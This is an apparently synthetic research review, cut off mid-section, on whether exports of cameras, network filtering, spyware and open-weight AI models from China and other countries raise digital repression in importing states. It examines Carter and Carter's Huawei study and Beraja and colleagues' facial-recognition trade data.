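# Do cheap open AI exports enable surveillance and repression in the countries that import them?

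## What is exported, what counts as repression, and how an effect can be shown

Foreign companies supply much of the equipment that governments use to watch, filter or cut off communications. The trade in its present form is about two decades old. It covers street cameras, telephone and internet networks, and software that breaks into phones, and it now includes AI models that anyone can download. Researchers disagree about whether these purchases increase digital repression, meaning a government's use of digital technology to monitor, censor, disconnect or punish people for political activity or speech.

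Polyakova and Meserole (2019), writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, described China as the supplier of choice for illiberal governments, and newspapers and the US Congress took up the same view. When Carter and Carter (2025) set out to test it in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, they found almost no quantitative evidence. Existing research on Chinese money abroad in general had found no sign that it contributed to state repression. Their own study of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, found more digital repression after its technology arrived in autocracies and no consistent effect in democracies. Effects are hard to show partly because nearly all the technology in this trade is dual-use. The network that lets a ministry block a newspaper also gives a town internet access.

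### Four kinds of export

Camera and recognition systems are the most visible exports. Cameras send video to a police command centre, where software turns each face into a string of numbers and searches a database for the nearest match. Vendors often sell these systems as one package, called a "safe city" or "smart city". In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) counted 250 export deals for such technology from China and 215 from the United States between 2008 and 2021. For smart-city deals alone, China had 158 and Germany came second with 124; the engineering firm Bosch is one of Germany's exporters. These are counts of announced deals, and prices were available for only about one in twenty.

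The second kind of export is installed in telephone or internet networks. Deep packet inspection equipment examines traffic as it passes and can log, slow or block it. Encryption somewhat limits what it can do. When a site is encrypted, the censor can usually tell which site a person is visiting but not which page, so a government that objects to one Wikipedia article has to block the whole site or leave the article available. Huawei and Geedge in China, Allot in Israel and Sandvine, which began in Canada, have all sold this type of equipment.

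Commercial spyware gets around encryption by secretly taking over the target's phone or computer and reading messages before the device encrypts them or after it decrypts them. It works on one target at a time, whereas cameras and network filters cover whole populations. Israeli firms, above all NSO Group, are the most prominent sellers in the public record, but Hacking Team in Italy and FinFisher in Germany sold similar products. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) cites press reports of Israeli companies selling espionage software to governments including those of Angola, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Nicaragua and the United Arab Emirates.

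AI models and services are the newest export. A language model can read, translate, summarise and sort text in bulk, which is the part of censorship and political monitoring that used to need many people. American companies such as OpenAI mostly sell access to models on their own servers, while China's DeepSeek and Alibaba publish models for download.

Real contracts do not fit neatly into these four categories. In Venezuela, the Chinese firm ZTE supplied the servers and payment application for a national identity card whose database records voting behaviour, party membership, social media use and medical history. This system may matter more to a Venezuelan than any camera. Sellers also provide engineers to run their systems and courses for the officials who will take them over.

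### Surveillance and repression

Surveillance is the collection of information about people. *The digital repression of social movements, protest, and activism* (Earl, Maher and Pan, 2022) uses "repression" for actions that raise the costs of activism or protest, or are intended to. The two overlap but are not the same. For example, the data of Beraja and colleagues include an Israeli sale to Brazil's federal police in 2020, which the seller advertised as a way to seize the assets of drug smugglers. Police who use the tool for that purpose are conducting surveillance but not repression, because they are not targeting activism or protest. Using the same tool against a trade union would be repression.

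Governments can also repress people without digital tools. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had roughly one spy for every 66 citizens, according to an estimate quoted by Frantz and colleagues, and any government can still use informers, prisons and beatings. Earl told Scientific American that governments had plenty of repressive tools before social media existed. Digital methods don't seem to replace the older ones. Frantz and colleagues found that dictatorships that rely more on digital repression also use more torture and political imprisonment, so imported tools may make a police state more efficient without making it less brutal.

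The line between surveillance and repression is hard to draw because being watched can itself be a punishment. People who believe the police read their messages change what they write. Political monitoring therefore counts as digital repression even when no one is arrested, while a traffic camera does not. A country's type of government does not settle the question either. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) traced six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found features that enable authoritarian practices, such as human oversight that exists only on paper, in both democracies and autocracies.

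### What "open weights" means

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training sets and that determine what the model does with an input. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers, study it and modify it (Stanford HAI, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025).

In the older arrangement, the customer sends text to a company's servers, which run the model and return the answer. The company can keep a log, refuse a request or close an account. The developer can do none of this once a user runs downloaded weights on their own computers, and it cannot recall a copy. The user can also retrain the model on new examples, for instance to stop it refusing certain tasks. However, the user must supply the computing power, which for the largest models means expensive chips. If a government uses DeepSeek's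 model through DeepSeek's own website, the company keeps the same control as in the older arrangement, even if the model is described as open.

"Open source" is a stricter term than "open weight". It implies that the developer also releases the training code and enough information about the training data for others to rebuild the model, under a licence that permits any use. Many open-weight models fall short of this. The difference matters little to a police ministry, because it can run a model without the training data and can ignore a licence that forbids surveillance unless a court can enforce it against the ministry.

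Stanford HAI also notes that there are strong open-weight models for speech, images and video. The fourth kind of export can therefore contribute to the first, because a contractor could build part of a camera system from free components.

### Added capacity, or a purchase that would have happened anyway

Suppose a president faces mass protests in March, buys a camera network in June and jails twice as many organisers the following year. One reading is that the cameras caused the increase by letting the police identify organisers they could not have identified otherwise. Frantz and colleagues make this argument more generally, saying that a regime once had to spend years recruiting and training thousands of loyal agents but can now buy the equipment and train a small group of officials.

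Another explanation is that the president had already decided on a crackdown and bought the cameras as part of it. This is called selection, where governments inclined to repress are the ones that buy, so purchases and repression rise together though neither causes the other. There is good evidence that something like this happens. Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies buy more Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest. *The Worldwide Web of Chinese and Russian Information Controls*, a working paper from Oxford's Centre for Technology and Global Affairs, found that these controls spread more readily to hybrid or authoritarian regimes, especially those with existing ties to Beijing or Moscow. But selection differs by product. Carter and Carter found that Huawei's transfers went to populous, poorer countries that already received Chinese aid, and once they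 accounted for such factors, autocracies were no more likely than democracies to get them.

Comparing buyers with similar countries that did not buy, before and after the purchase, removes part of the selection problem. It measures only changes in repression, so a government's long record of jailing journalists is not mistaken for an effect of the purchase. The method cannot easily account for a government that becomes more repressive around the time it buys. If protests lead a government both to buy cameras and to arrest more people, arrests will rise after the cameras arrive and the rise will look like an effect of the cameras. The cameras may also have contributed to the arrests, in which case a simple comparison would find a real effect but overstate it.

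Substitution is a separate problem. The equipment may well add capacity, but the buyer could have bought it from someone else. If a Chinese vendor had refused the president, an Israeli or German one might have taken the order. In that case the technology matters regardless of who exports it, which weakens the case for export controls that only one country applies.

Governments that lose a cheap supplier cannot always replace it, because the alternatives cost more. Huawei's telecoms equipment can be as much as 30 per cent cheaper than its competitors', partly because of state subsidies, and Chinese state loans lower the cost further. A rich government can pay more for another supplier, but a poor one may wait years or go without, so cheap exports are most likely to change what poor governments can do. The argument is stronger for free models, because users pay only for hardware and staff.

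### Four links between a control and its purpose

Export controls, blacklists and company withdrawals are ultimately meant to reduce repression, but most of the evidence about them concerns more immediate effects. The path from these measures to less repression can be divided into four steps.

| Link | What would show it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The measure hurts the seller | Lost revenue, a lower share price, investors leaving | The seller goes on shipping to the same police, at a lower profit |
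| The buyer receives less | Cancelled contracts, falling deliveries | Another seller fills the order, or the equipment already in place keeps running |
| The buyer's capability falls | Blocked sites become reachable, cameras fail for want of parts | Officials fall back on informers, arrests or a full internet shutdown |
| Repression falls | Fewer arrests for online posts, less censorship | The cause may be something else, such as the end of a protest wave |

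Evidence of an effect on one link does not show an effect on the others. A blacklist that halves a company's share price has hurt the company, but it may not have changed policing abroad. Likewise, if repression falls while deliveries continue as before, the control probably did not cause the fall.

A government that imports a tool of repression may be unable to use it, or may be able to but choose not to. Steven Feldstein, a political scientist whose work Carter and Carter draw on, documented several governments that imported tools of digital repression and then had difficulty using them. In 72 countries, researchers have found Huawei network boxes that can inspect traffic, and in at least 18 of those they found evidence that governments used the boxes to censor. Some of the other 54 governments may be censoring with them undetected, but it is unlikely that all of them are. With AI models,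 copies that have already been downloaded will still run even if a sanction ruins the developer.

### How researchers measure repression

Most cross-country work relies on V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in which country experts score political institutions and practices year by year. The digital questions have their own survey. The *Digital Society Survey Codebook* (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2026) gives their exact wording, which keeps the third link separate from the fourth. One question asks whether the government could block websites, regardless of whether it does. Another asks how often it blocks political content, from "extremely often" to "never, or almost never". A statistical model then combines the experts' answers into one score with a margin of uncertainty, allowing for disagreement among them.

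The scores reach back to 2000, and Hivos' *Guidebook on Monitoring Sources for P6* (2026) puts the coverage of the filtering question at 179 countries. No other source offers that span. The codebook asks for at least five experts per country, year and question, and advises against using scores based on three or fewer, a problem mainly in small countries. Estimates also change slightly between releases as the pool of experts changes. *Is remote measurement a better assessment of internet censorship than expert analysis?* (Fletcher and Hayes-Birchler, 2023) points out that the digital scores for years before 2018 were assigned retroactively. An expert who scored a country's internet for 2012 did so years later, and may have been influenced by what they had since read about Chinese cameras.

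Researchers disagree about whether expert ratings of democracy are too pessimistic. Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked at indicators that need no judgement, such as how well incumbents do in elections, and found little sign of the worldwide democratic decline that expert scores show. They suggest that coder bias may explain the difference, but also that leaders may have moved to subtler methods that election results miss. Crasnow (2025), in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, treats the dispute as partly about what objectivity is. For studies of imported technology, the serious problem would be experts marking down countries they know have bought Chinese equipment, because that bias would look exactly like an effect of the equipment. Marking every country down equally would not distort comparisons between buyers and non-buyers. Carter and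 Carter tested for selective bias by checking whether Chinese aid, weapons or loans also went with worse scores, and found that they did not. This is evidence against a general bias about China, but weaker evidence against a specific bias about Huawei.

Event counts avoid expert judgement by listing individual incidents. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, records internet shutdowns from volunteers' reports and automated detection, and confirms them through local contacts, companies and the press. It documented 283 shutdowns in 39 countries in 2023, up from 78 in 27 countries in 2016. Its entries can be checked, but it misses shutdowns that nobody can confirm, and a government can pass off a shutdown as a technical fault. Fletcher and Hayes-Birchler compared Access Now with V-Dem and with Freedom House, an American organisation that also uses experts, over 325 country-years from 2016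 to 2020. In 64 per cent of cases, the three agreed on whether a government had shut down the internet. V-Dem alone reported a shutdown in 19 per cent, and Access Now alone in about 1 per cent. They conclude that experts are more likely to report censorship that did not happen, and that event counts are more likely to miss censorship that did, especially in very repressive states in the Middle East and Central Asia. No one has an event count for surveillance, because being watched leaves no incident to record.

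Documented cases come from journalists, court files, leaked contracts and forensic examination of phones. Only these cases can show the mechanism, meaning which officer used which product against which person, but they can't show how common such use is. They also come disproportionately from places where someone was able to investigate. Sania and colleagues, for example, could study only systems with enough public information in English. Sellers and buyers also try to limit what becomes public. Under Huawei's contract for the safe-city project in Mauritius, the police and the national telecoms company had to invoke confidentiality when civil society groups asked questions.

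## Huawei's technology transfers and digital repression, 2000–2017

Carter and Carter compared governments that received Huawei projects between 2000 and 2017 with governments that did not, to test whether digital repression then rose more among the recipients. They describe their study as the first cross-country evidence that plausibly shows cause and effect.

### What the data count

The list of projects comes from AidData, a research lab at William & Mary, a university in Virginia. China does not publish comprehensive figures on its aid and lending, so AidData compiles its own data from loan agreements, embassy websites, parliamentary reports and the press. Its Huawei list has 153 projects in 64 countries. Carter and Carter value the projects at roughly $1.6 billion.

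Huawei sold far more than this abroad. *Tracking Chinese Development Finance*, by Custer, Dreher and colleagues, explains that the list includes only projects that Huawei or its subsidiaries financed through aid or credit. If a phone company bought Huawei equipment with its own money, the purchase is missing, and its country may count as having received nothing. *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a summary of the study from the Stanford research centre CDDRL, therefore wrongly describes the data as covering all Huawei contracts.

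Communications projects make up about 90 per cent of the transfers' value, and energy projects make up most of the rest. Training and education projects are numerous but account for almost none of the value. The median transfer is $1.2 million, slightly more than the value of a package of 20 street cameras for Kampala, Uganda's capital. Indonesia received by far the most, $391 million, of which $300 million was a single credit to its state-owned telecoms company in 2009.

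### Who received the transfers, and at what price

Democracies received about 55 per cent of the total value of Huawei's transfers and autocracies 45 per cent, but without Indonesia, nearly 70 per cent went to autocracies. The apparent preference for autocracies disappears after controlling for population, income and Chinese aid. Coup attempts and natural resources made no difference either, so Huawei's transfers, unlike Chinese facial recognition, did not go disproportionately to unstable autocracies.

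The lack of regime bias removes one concern about selection, but autocracies planning to tighten control may still have been more eager than other autocracies to accept a transfer.

Carter and Carter attribute Huawei's appeal in poorer countries to its discount of up to 30 per cent, and low prices appear to have helped it in Nigeria. In 2009 the Nigerian branch of Airtel, a mobile operator, bought most of its equipment from the Swedish firm Ericsson. By 2016 half came from Huawei, according to research quoted in *How Huawei could survive Trump*, an article on the political science website Good Authority. Huawei's customers can also get loans, which may matter more than the discount to a government short of cash. The state-owned China Development Bank gave Huawei credit lines of $10 billion in 2004 and $20 billion in 2009, which probably funded Huawei's loans to its customers. Chinese state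 banks also lend directly to operators that buy from Huawei. Rivals have been unable to match these packages, according to Good Authority's *Huawei has an advantage in its push for global dominance*.

Carter and Carter's study measures the effect of getting a Huawei project compared with not getting one. It does not compare Huawei with another supplier or test what a recipient would have bought at a higher price.

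### Predicting what would have happened otherwise

Carter and Carter estimated what countries such as Ethiopia would have done without Huawei, using generalized synthetic control, a method developed by the political scientist Yiqing Xu. They ran it separately for autocracies and democracies.

The method starts with countries of the same regime type that received no transfers and identifies changes in repression scores that many of them share. For example, many autocracies might filter the internet more heavily after a wave of protests abroad. Some countries follow these shared changes closely and others hardly at all.

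Next, the method estimates how strongly a recipient followed each shared movement, choosing the values that best reproduce the country's actual scores in the years before its transfer.

Finally, the method predicts what the recipient's scores would have been in the years after the transfer without it, using the movements among non-recipients in those years, weighted by the strengths from the previous step. The gap between the actual and predicted scores is the estimated effect for that country and year. If an autocracy's predicted score five years after its transfer is 0.8 and the experts' actual score is 1.2, the estimated effect for that year is 0.4. The figure that Carter and Carter report is the average of these gaps over all recipients and years.

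In symbols, the model is

Y_it = β_it · Treated_it + δX_it + λ_i f_t + ε_it

where Y_it is the repression score of country i in year t. Treated_it is 1 from the year of the transfer onwards and 0 otherwise, so β_it is the effect. The shared movements are f_t, and λ_i is how strongly country i follows them. X_it holds other characteristics of the country, and ε_it is what remains unexplained.

Carter and Carter used a variant called matrix completion, which arranges the data in a table with a row for each country and a column for each year. The cells for recipient countries after their transfers are left blank, and the method fills them in from patterns in the rest of the table, including the recipients' own earlier years.

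Carter and Carter used synthetic control, which, unlike a simpler before-and-after comparison, does not assume that recipients and non-recipients would have followed parallel trends without the transfers. The method needs data from before each transfer, so they required at least five years of it, which excludes countries that received a transfer early.

They also adjusted for protests, violent repression, coups, presidential elections, national income and access to electricity. Protests are the most important of these, but the protest count is only a rough measure of how threatened a government feels.

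### The estimates for autocracies

Carter and Carter used four V-Dem scores: how often a government filters political content, how often it shuts down the internet, how thoroughly it monitors political content on social media, and how likely it is to arrest someone for a political post. All four measure governments' actions rather than their capabilities. Higher scores here mean more repression.

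They repeated the analysis for five definitions of a recipient, from countries that received at least $250,000 (40 countries of both regime types) to those that received at least $10 million (19 countries). The table gives the estimated rise in autocracies, with the standard error in brackets. As a rule of thumb, chance alone is unlikely to produce an estimate more than twice its standard error.

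| Transfer of at least | Filtering | Shutdowns | Social media monitoring | Arrests for posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 0.279 (0.088) | 0.317 (0.083) | 0.275 (0.122) | 0.194 (0.062) |
| $500,000 | 0.299 (0.089) | 0.344 (0.088) | 0.278 (0.143) | 0.177 (0.070) |
| $1 million | 0.399 (0.093) | 0.433 (0.102) | 0.395 (0.165) | 0.207 (0.077) |
| $5 million | 0.424 (0.097) | 0.451 (0.110) | 0.414 (0.189) | 0.209 (0.084) |
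| $10 million | 0.481 (0.134) | 0.473 (0.147) | 0.419 (0.231) | 0.131 (0.109) |

All twenty estimates are positive. The estimates for filtering and shutdowns are the most precise. Those for monitoring are nearly as large but much less precise, and the estimated effect on arrests is about half the size.

V-Dem scores have no natural unit, so Carter and Carter compared each effect with the gap between the average autocracy and the average democracy. For filtering, the average autocracy scores 0.94, almost exactly Uganda's score in 2021. The average democracy scores −1.28, close to Canada, France and the United States, which makes the gap 2.22. A transfer of at least $1 million raised filtering by 0.399, about 18 per cent of the gap. The figure is 13 per cent at the $250,000 threshold and 22 per cent at $10 million. These changes are noticeable in governments that mostly censored already, but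 much too small to account for the difference between a country like Uganda and one like Canada.

The effects take a year or two to appear and then hold steady or grow slightly. Ten years after a transfer, the rise in shutdowns is about 35 per cent of the gap between regimes, although that figure comes only from countries that received transfers early. The delay is consistent with the time engineers need to install equipment and officials need to learn to use it. It is less consistent with rulers ordering cameras during a crackdown, because repression would then rise at once.

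Estimates also grow with the size of the transfer, as one would expect if the equipment mattered. However, every country that received $10 million is also in the $250,000 group, so the large projects may be responsible for much of the effect at the lower thresholds.

### "No effect" in democracies

The article's abstract reports no effect in democracies, while its conclusion reports "no clear or consistent effect", which fits the numbers better.

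| Transfer of at least | Filtering | Shutdowns | Social media monitoring | Arrests for posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 0.140 (0.059) | −0.117 (0.108) | 0.205 (0.110) | −0.093 (0.152) |
| $500,000 | 0.124 (0.064) | −0.118 (0.122) | 0.186 (0.115) | −0.149 (0.165) |
| $1 million | 0.077 (0.052) | −0.125 (0.135) | 0.203 (0.135) | −0.180 (0.176) |
| $5 million | 0.100 (0.052) | −0.100 (0.155) | 0.228 (0.151) | −0.207 (0.203) |
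| $10 million | 0.092 (0.056) | −0.131 (0.168) | 0.241 (0.156) | −0.248 (0.217) |

Filtering rises slightly at every threshold. At $250,000 the estimate is more than twice its standard error, but it equals only about 6 per cent of the gap between regimes. Shutdowns and arrests may fall slightly, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm this.

At the $250,000 threshold, the estimated effect of Huawei's projects on social media monitoring is 0.205 for democracies and 0.275 for autocracies. The difference is 0.07, with a standard error of about 0.16 if the errors in the two groups are independent, so the effect could easily be the same in both. At $1 million the difference grows to 0.19, but its standard error is 0.21. The data therefore do not show that Huawei's projects increased monitoring more in autocracies than in democracies. The main difference between the two groups on this measure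 is that the estimates for autocracies are larger relative to their standard errors.

The contrast between regimes is much stronger for shutdowns. With transfers of at least $1 million, the estimate is 0.433 in autocracies and −0.125 in democracies, a difference of more than three standard errors. For filtering, the estimates for the two groups differ clearly from $1 million upwards. For arrests, the evidence of a difference is borderline.

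### Guardrails, and the case of Costa Rica

Carter and Carter offer two reasons why autocracies and democracies should differ. Autocrats have more to gain from blocking protest. Elected governments have more reason to want the same networks for growth and public services, and courts, legislatures and journalists can punish them for misuse.

To test the second reason, Carter and Carter estimated how the effect of a transfer varied with several features of democracy that V-Dem scores separately. Synthetic control cannot do this, so they used a difference-in-differences model, which compares changes in countries before and after their transfers with changes elsewhere. Democracies with an active civil society, working courts and free media were less likely to use Huawei's transfers for digital repression. Where these institutions were weak, governments turned to shutdowns and social media monitoring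 more than to filtering or arrests. Carter and Carter suggest that monitoring is attractive because few people notice it, which would also explain why democracies look most like autocracies on this measure.

They do not rank the guardrails. Countries with good courts also tend to have free newspapers, so it would be hard to tell which of the two limits repression. The general result has exceptions, such as Zambia, where an elected government used Huawei's technology against journalists. CDDRL also lists India, which shuts down the internet more than almost any other country, but gives no evidence that Huawei's equipment was involved.

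Costa Rica is the paper's main example of guardrails at work. It was the fourth-largest recipient and the only one of the top twenty that Freedom House rates "Free". Internet use there rose from 36.5 per cent of the population in 2010 to 82.7 per cent in 2021, partly because of Huawei's projects. In 2018 President Carlos Alvarado quietly set up a unit that gathered confidential personal data from other parts of government. He later said it was meant to improve policy. Prosecutors raided the presidential offices in 2020, senior officials resigned, the legislature held hearings, and Alvarado closed the unit.

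The case shows a democracy stopping its president from misusing data. It is weaker evidence about Huawei, because the unit drew on records the government already held, and Carter and Carter do not report that it used Huawei equipment.

*AidData and RAND release new dataset, report on China’s AI exports* (Solomon, 2023) describes 155 Chinese projects in 51 countries that involved AI or the infrastructure for it. Most of the recipient countries lacked robust data protection laws at the end of 2017. But these projects were much more likely than China's other projects to go to countries that had such laws, possibly because countries with more experience of AI both import more of it and regulate it sooner.

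### Checks on the result

The main threat to a causal interpretation is that recipient governments may already have been growing more repressive before Huawei's technology arrived. In a placebo test, Carter and Carter hid some of the years before each transfer, used the model to predict the scores for those years, and compared the predictions with the real scores. The two matched, which makes it unlikely that repression was already rising. The test cannot rule out that a government became more repressive for other reasons in the same year as its transfer.

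The study tested whether any growth of the internet invites repression, whoever builds the network. It found no link between digital repression and internet use, broadband subscriptions or fixed telephone lines. It concludes that Huawei's transfers are distinctive, but the test is not enough to show that. Subscriptions measure how many people are online, so they cannot show whether governments would have behaved differently if their new networks had come from Ericsson or Nokia, which can also supply equipment for intercepting traffic.

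Chinese aid, loans and weapons showed no effect on digital repression comparable to that of Huawei's transfers. This suggests that the effect doesn't come from Chinese support in general, even though Huawei's recipients tend to receive other Chinese money. It is also evidence against a general bias among V-Dem's experts. Huawei's networks also did not stimulate protests, which might otherwise have provoked the repression.

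Carter and Carter found a similar pattern using Freedom House's internet freedom scores. Conditions worsened in autocracies after transfers, with more obstacles to access and more violations of users' rights. Scores improved in democracies, mainly because of better access and available content. Freedom House covers fewer countries over a shorter period, and it also relies on expert judgement. The agreement between the two sources is evidence that the results don't come from a quirk in V-Dem's questions, but it is weaker evidence against bias from a belief about Huawei that both groups of experts might share.

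In further checks, Carter and Carter moved the dividing line between autocracy and democracy, used other definitions of democracy, and required anywhere from three to eight years of earlier data instead of five. The results did not change in substance.

### What the data leave out

Huawei's contracts often forbid buyers from disclosing them, so some countries that the study treats as non-recipients must have had projects. Carter and Carter argue that this makes their estimates a lower bound. If a hidden recipient in the comparison group becomes more repressive, the predicted level of repression for known recipients rises, and the gap between their predicted and actual repression shrinks.

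The reasoning is sound for that error, which could be large. By 2019 Huawei had installed safe-city systems in more than 100 countries, compared with 64 in the data. But the estimates are a lower bound only if no other error inflates them, and expert bias about Huawei or crackdowns that coincide with a transfer could inflate them.

The data also lack detail on what each project contained. A safe-city system and a computer course for students both count as transfers. The authors reasonably use a project's price as a rough guide to its content, but the results do not show whether filters, cameras or training caused the harm. A control aimed at one of them would need other evidence.

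The study also leaves out other firms. Carter and Carter argue that Huawei is a good stand-in for Chinese suppliers because its systems often contain software from smaller companies such as YITU, a facial recognition firm. But the study does not run an equivalent test on Western or Israeli suppliers, so it cannot show that Chinese technology is worse than the alternatives.

The sample ends in 2017, before much of the camera boom. Huawei listed 40 countries with its smart-city technology that year, and a count for 2018 found at least 90. AidData's *China's Global Loans and Grants Dataset, Version 1.0* (2025) covers Chinese state lending up to 2023, but the Huawei study has not been extended past 2017.

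### The earlier study of Africa

Carter and Carter first studied the question in Africa alone, in a 2022 working paper. Africa received 84 of the 153 projects, worth nearly $400 million, and 81 per cent of that value went to autocracies. Cameroon and Chad each received more than all of Africa's democracies combined.

The paper found more digital repression in autocracies with all three of its methods, but the size of the increase varied. For transfers of at least $10 million, the estimated rise in filtering was 0.574 under synthetic control and 0.272 under difference-in-differences. For shutdowns, the estimates were 0.390 and 0.086. Carter and Carter call the estimates from their methods very similar, but the two for shutdowns differ more than fourfold. Small transfers had no clear effect under synthetic control, and under difference-in-differences, monitoring fell after transfers of at least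 $500,000.

The results for African democracies are even less certain. Difference-in-differences estimates show that shutdowns rose by 0.193 after transfers of at least $500,000 and by 0.468 after transfers of at least $5 million. Both increases are clearly statistically significant, but synthetic control estimates show no rise. Only five democracies had passed the lower threshold and three the higher one, so a single country could determine the result. The later global study covers many more countries, which is a good reason to prefer its estimates.

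In their paper on Africa, Carter and Carter tested directly for selection by checking whether a rise in digital repression in one year predicted a Huawei transfer in the next. It did not. They also found that transfers came with more filtering and more arrests over posts but had essentially no effect on large-scale violent repression, such as massacres and force against crowds.

### Chinese aid in general

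*China and the World Bank* (Gehring, Kaplan and Wong, 2022) found that Chinese aid was associated with more government repression and greater public acceptance of authoritarian norms, though Carter and Carter cite it as finding no link between Chinese money and state repression. World Bank aid, by contrast, strengthened democratic values. The study also found that Chinese aid did not increase conflict or protest in Africa, and that governments used less violence against civilians where it arrived.

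Their method also had to deal with selection, because a donor may avoid a region at war. An earlier account, *How does China's development model affect state stability in African countries?* (Wong, Kaplan and Gehring, 2020), explains how. They matched the locations of aid projects to the locations of conflicts and crackdowns. They then used yearly changes in the total money China had available, which a local riot cannot influence, to compare regions that usually gain more from increases with regions that gain less. Doubling Chinese aid cut the probability of government violence against civilians in a region from 3.4 to 1.5 per cent. But repression, which here includes non-lethal measures, rose in regions where China was first becoming active.

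Chinese finance may not be unusual in its effects on repression. Che (2021) compared Chinese finance in Africa with finance from traditional donors and found more similarities than differences.

These findings can all be true because Gehring and his co-authors counted crackdowns on the ground in African regions, while Carter and Carter used national scores for digital repression. But Huawei's recipients tend to be countries that already receive Chinese aid, so if that aid itself makes governments more repressive, part of Huawei's apparent effect could come from a closer relationship with Beijing. The strongest evidence against that explanation is Carter and Carter's finding that aid without Huawei left the digital scores unchanged.

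## The trade in facial recognition, 2008–2021

Carter and Carter could track only one supplier, and only on projects funded by Chinese aid or credit. Beraja and colleagues counted sales by every supplier they could find and asked which governments buy surveillance AI, from whom, and when. Their answers bear mainly on the problem of selection. The latest version is from April 2025. According to Kao's website, the *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal, has invited the team to resubmit it.

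### Finding the deals

International trade statistics have no category for AI, so the team built its own list of deals from company announcements and news reports. It started with the bibliography of *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, Feldstein's 2019 report for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. A program collected the text of the 1,300 sources, and language-processing software picked out the exporter, importer, year and company. At least one research assistant then checked each entry. Only 313 of the 1,300 sources described an actual deal.

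Next, they searched the websites of all the firms in Feldstein's report, along with news coverage of them. These 15,351 sources brought the total to 1,377 deals. A report about surveillance states might have picked out unusual companies, so they also searched for exports by 2,878 surveillance AI firms listed in Capital IQ, a financial database. The final count was 1,636 deals, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing countries. Most of the analysis uses the 100 largest economies, which account for 1,488 of the deals. Within that group, China sold to 83 countries and the United States to 57.

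Human checking removes deals that never happened. To see how many real deals the software missed, the researchers read all 206 Google sources it had rejected and found two. That is a low error rate for sorting documents, but the test cannot detect sales that nobody announced.

Companies announce some sales to governments with poor reputations. The study reproduces press releases about a Chinese sale to Saudi Arabia and an American sale to Kuwait. American firms may still be more reluctant to publicise such customers, so the team repeated its comparisons of China with the rest of the world after removing the United States. The results hardly changed, which supports the finding that China sells more surveillance AI than other countries do. This check does not support the finding that American sales do not favour autocracies, because that finding depends on which sales American firms chose to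 announce.

The list is also broader than facial recognition for police forces. It includes sales to private companies because many of them are subcontractors on government projects. One entry is the security equipment that Bosch supplied for the bridge linking Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao. The researchers therefore repeated their main tests on smart-city deals alone, where the buyers are explicitly governments.

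### China's advantage over other exporters

China exports a lot of everything, so a high count of surveillance deals might show only that it is a large trading country. To allow for this, Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI with 16 categories of other advanced goods in United Nations trade statistics. Their model is

trade_ijs = β0 + β1 · China_i + β2 · AI_s + β3 · (China_i × AI_s) + X_ij + u_ijs

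where trade_ijs is 1 if country i sells product s to country j and 0 otherwise. China_i is 1 if the exporter is China, and AI_s is 1 if the product is surveillance AI. X_ij holds the size of the two economies, the distance between them and other controls, and u_ijs is what remains unexplained. The estimates give the chance of a sale in four situations, measured against the first.

| Exporter and product | Difference in the chance of a sale |
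|---|---|
| Other countries, other advanced goods | 0 (baseline) |
| China, other advanced goods | −0.026 |
| Other countries, surveillance AI | −0.356 |
| China, surveillance AI | +0.092 |

China is 11.8 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI than another advanced good, while other countries are 35.6 points less likely to do so. The study's headline figure of 0.474 (standard error 0.030) is the difference between these two gaps. The gap between China's AI exports and its other advanced exports is only 0.118, although the paper describes it as 0.474. The remaining 0.356 comes from how rarely other countries sell surveillance AI.

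Only 33 of the 100 largest economies exported any facial recognition technology, so many of those other countries sold none. The United States, China's nearest rival, is a fairer comparison. Against it alone, China's advantage is much smaller but still clear, at 0.172 with a standard error of 0.043.

### Which governments buy from China

The team divided importers by their Polity score, a widely used rating of political institutions. Among the 100 largest economies, it classed the 52 scoring below 7 as autocracies or weak democracies and the other 48 as mature democracies.

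Mature democracies buy more surveillance AI overall than autocracies and weak democracies, averaging 18.2 deals each against 8.5. They also buy more from American firms, averaging 2.4 deals against 0.8. Chinese sales are the exception, averaging 1.6 deals per mature democracy and 2.2 per autocracy or weak democracy.

These averages do not account for differences in size and location between autocracies and democracies, or for the possibility that China's trade in general favours one group. After adjusting for both, China is an estimated 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies, relative to its other advanced exports (coefficient 0.222, standard error 0.103). The same estimate for American exports is −0.015 (standard error 0.077), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A regression that pools the two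 exporters puts the difference between them at 0.324, more than three times its standard error.

Chinese aid does not explain the pattern. Countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI, and the lean is 0.218 after accounting for aid.

Income is harder to rule out, because autocracies and weak democracies are poorer on average. Beraja and colleagues reran their model, replacing regime type with each of 167 other characteristics of the importing countries in turn. Countries with above-median national income per head leaned away from Chinese surveillance AI by 0.242, slightly more than autocracies leaned towards it. The main model controls for the total size of the economy, but Beraja and colleagues do not test regime type and income per head in the same regression. Some of the lean may therefore reflect poverty rather than regime type, as Huawei's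 apparent preference for autocracies partly did. Beraja and colleagues also reported, in an earlier summary published through Brookings, that the lean was strongest among autocracies and weak democracies with little AI investment of their own, which suggests that many of them buy technology from China that they cannot make themselves.

*Can Big Brother Travel* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis, argues that researchers substantially overstate China's export of digital repression. Access to the thesis is restricted, so few people can check its analysis.

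### Purchases in years of unrest

The team measured unrest with GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports around the world. They then tested whether a country was more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years when it had more unrest than usual. Comparing each country with itself over time controls for lasting differences between countries.

The table shows the change in purchases when unrest is one standard deviation higher, with the standard error in brackets. The estimates control for each country's trend, its total trade and the size of its economy, and use the year before the unrest as the baseline.

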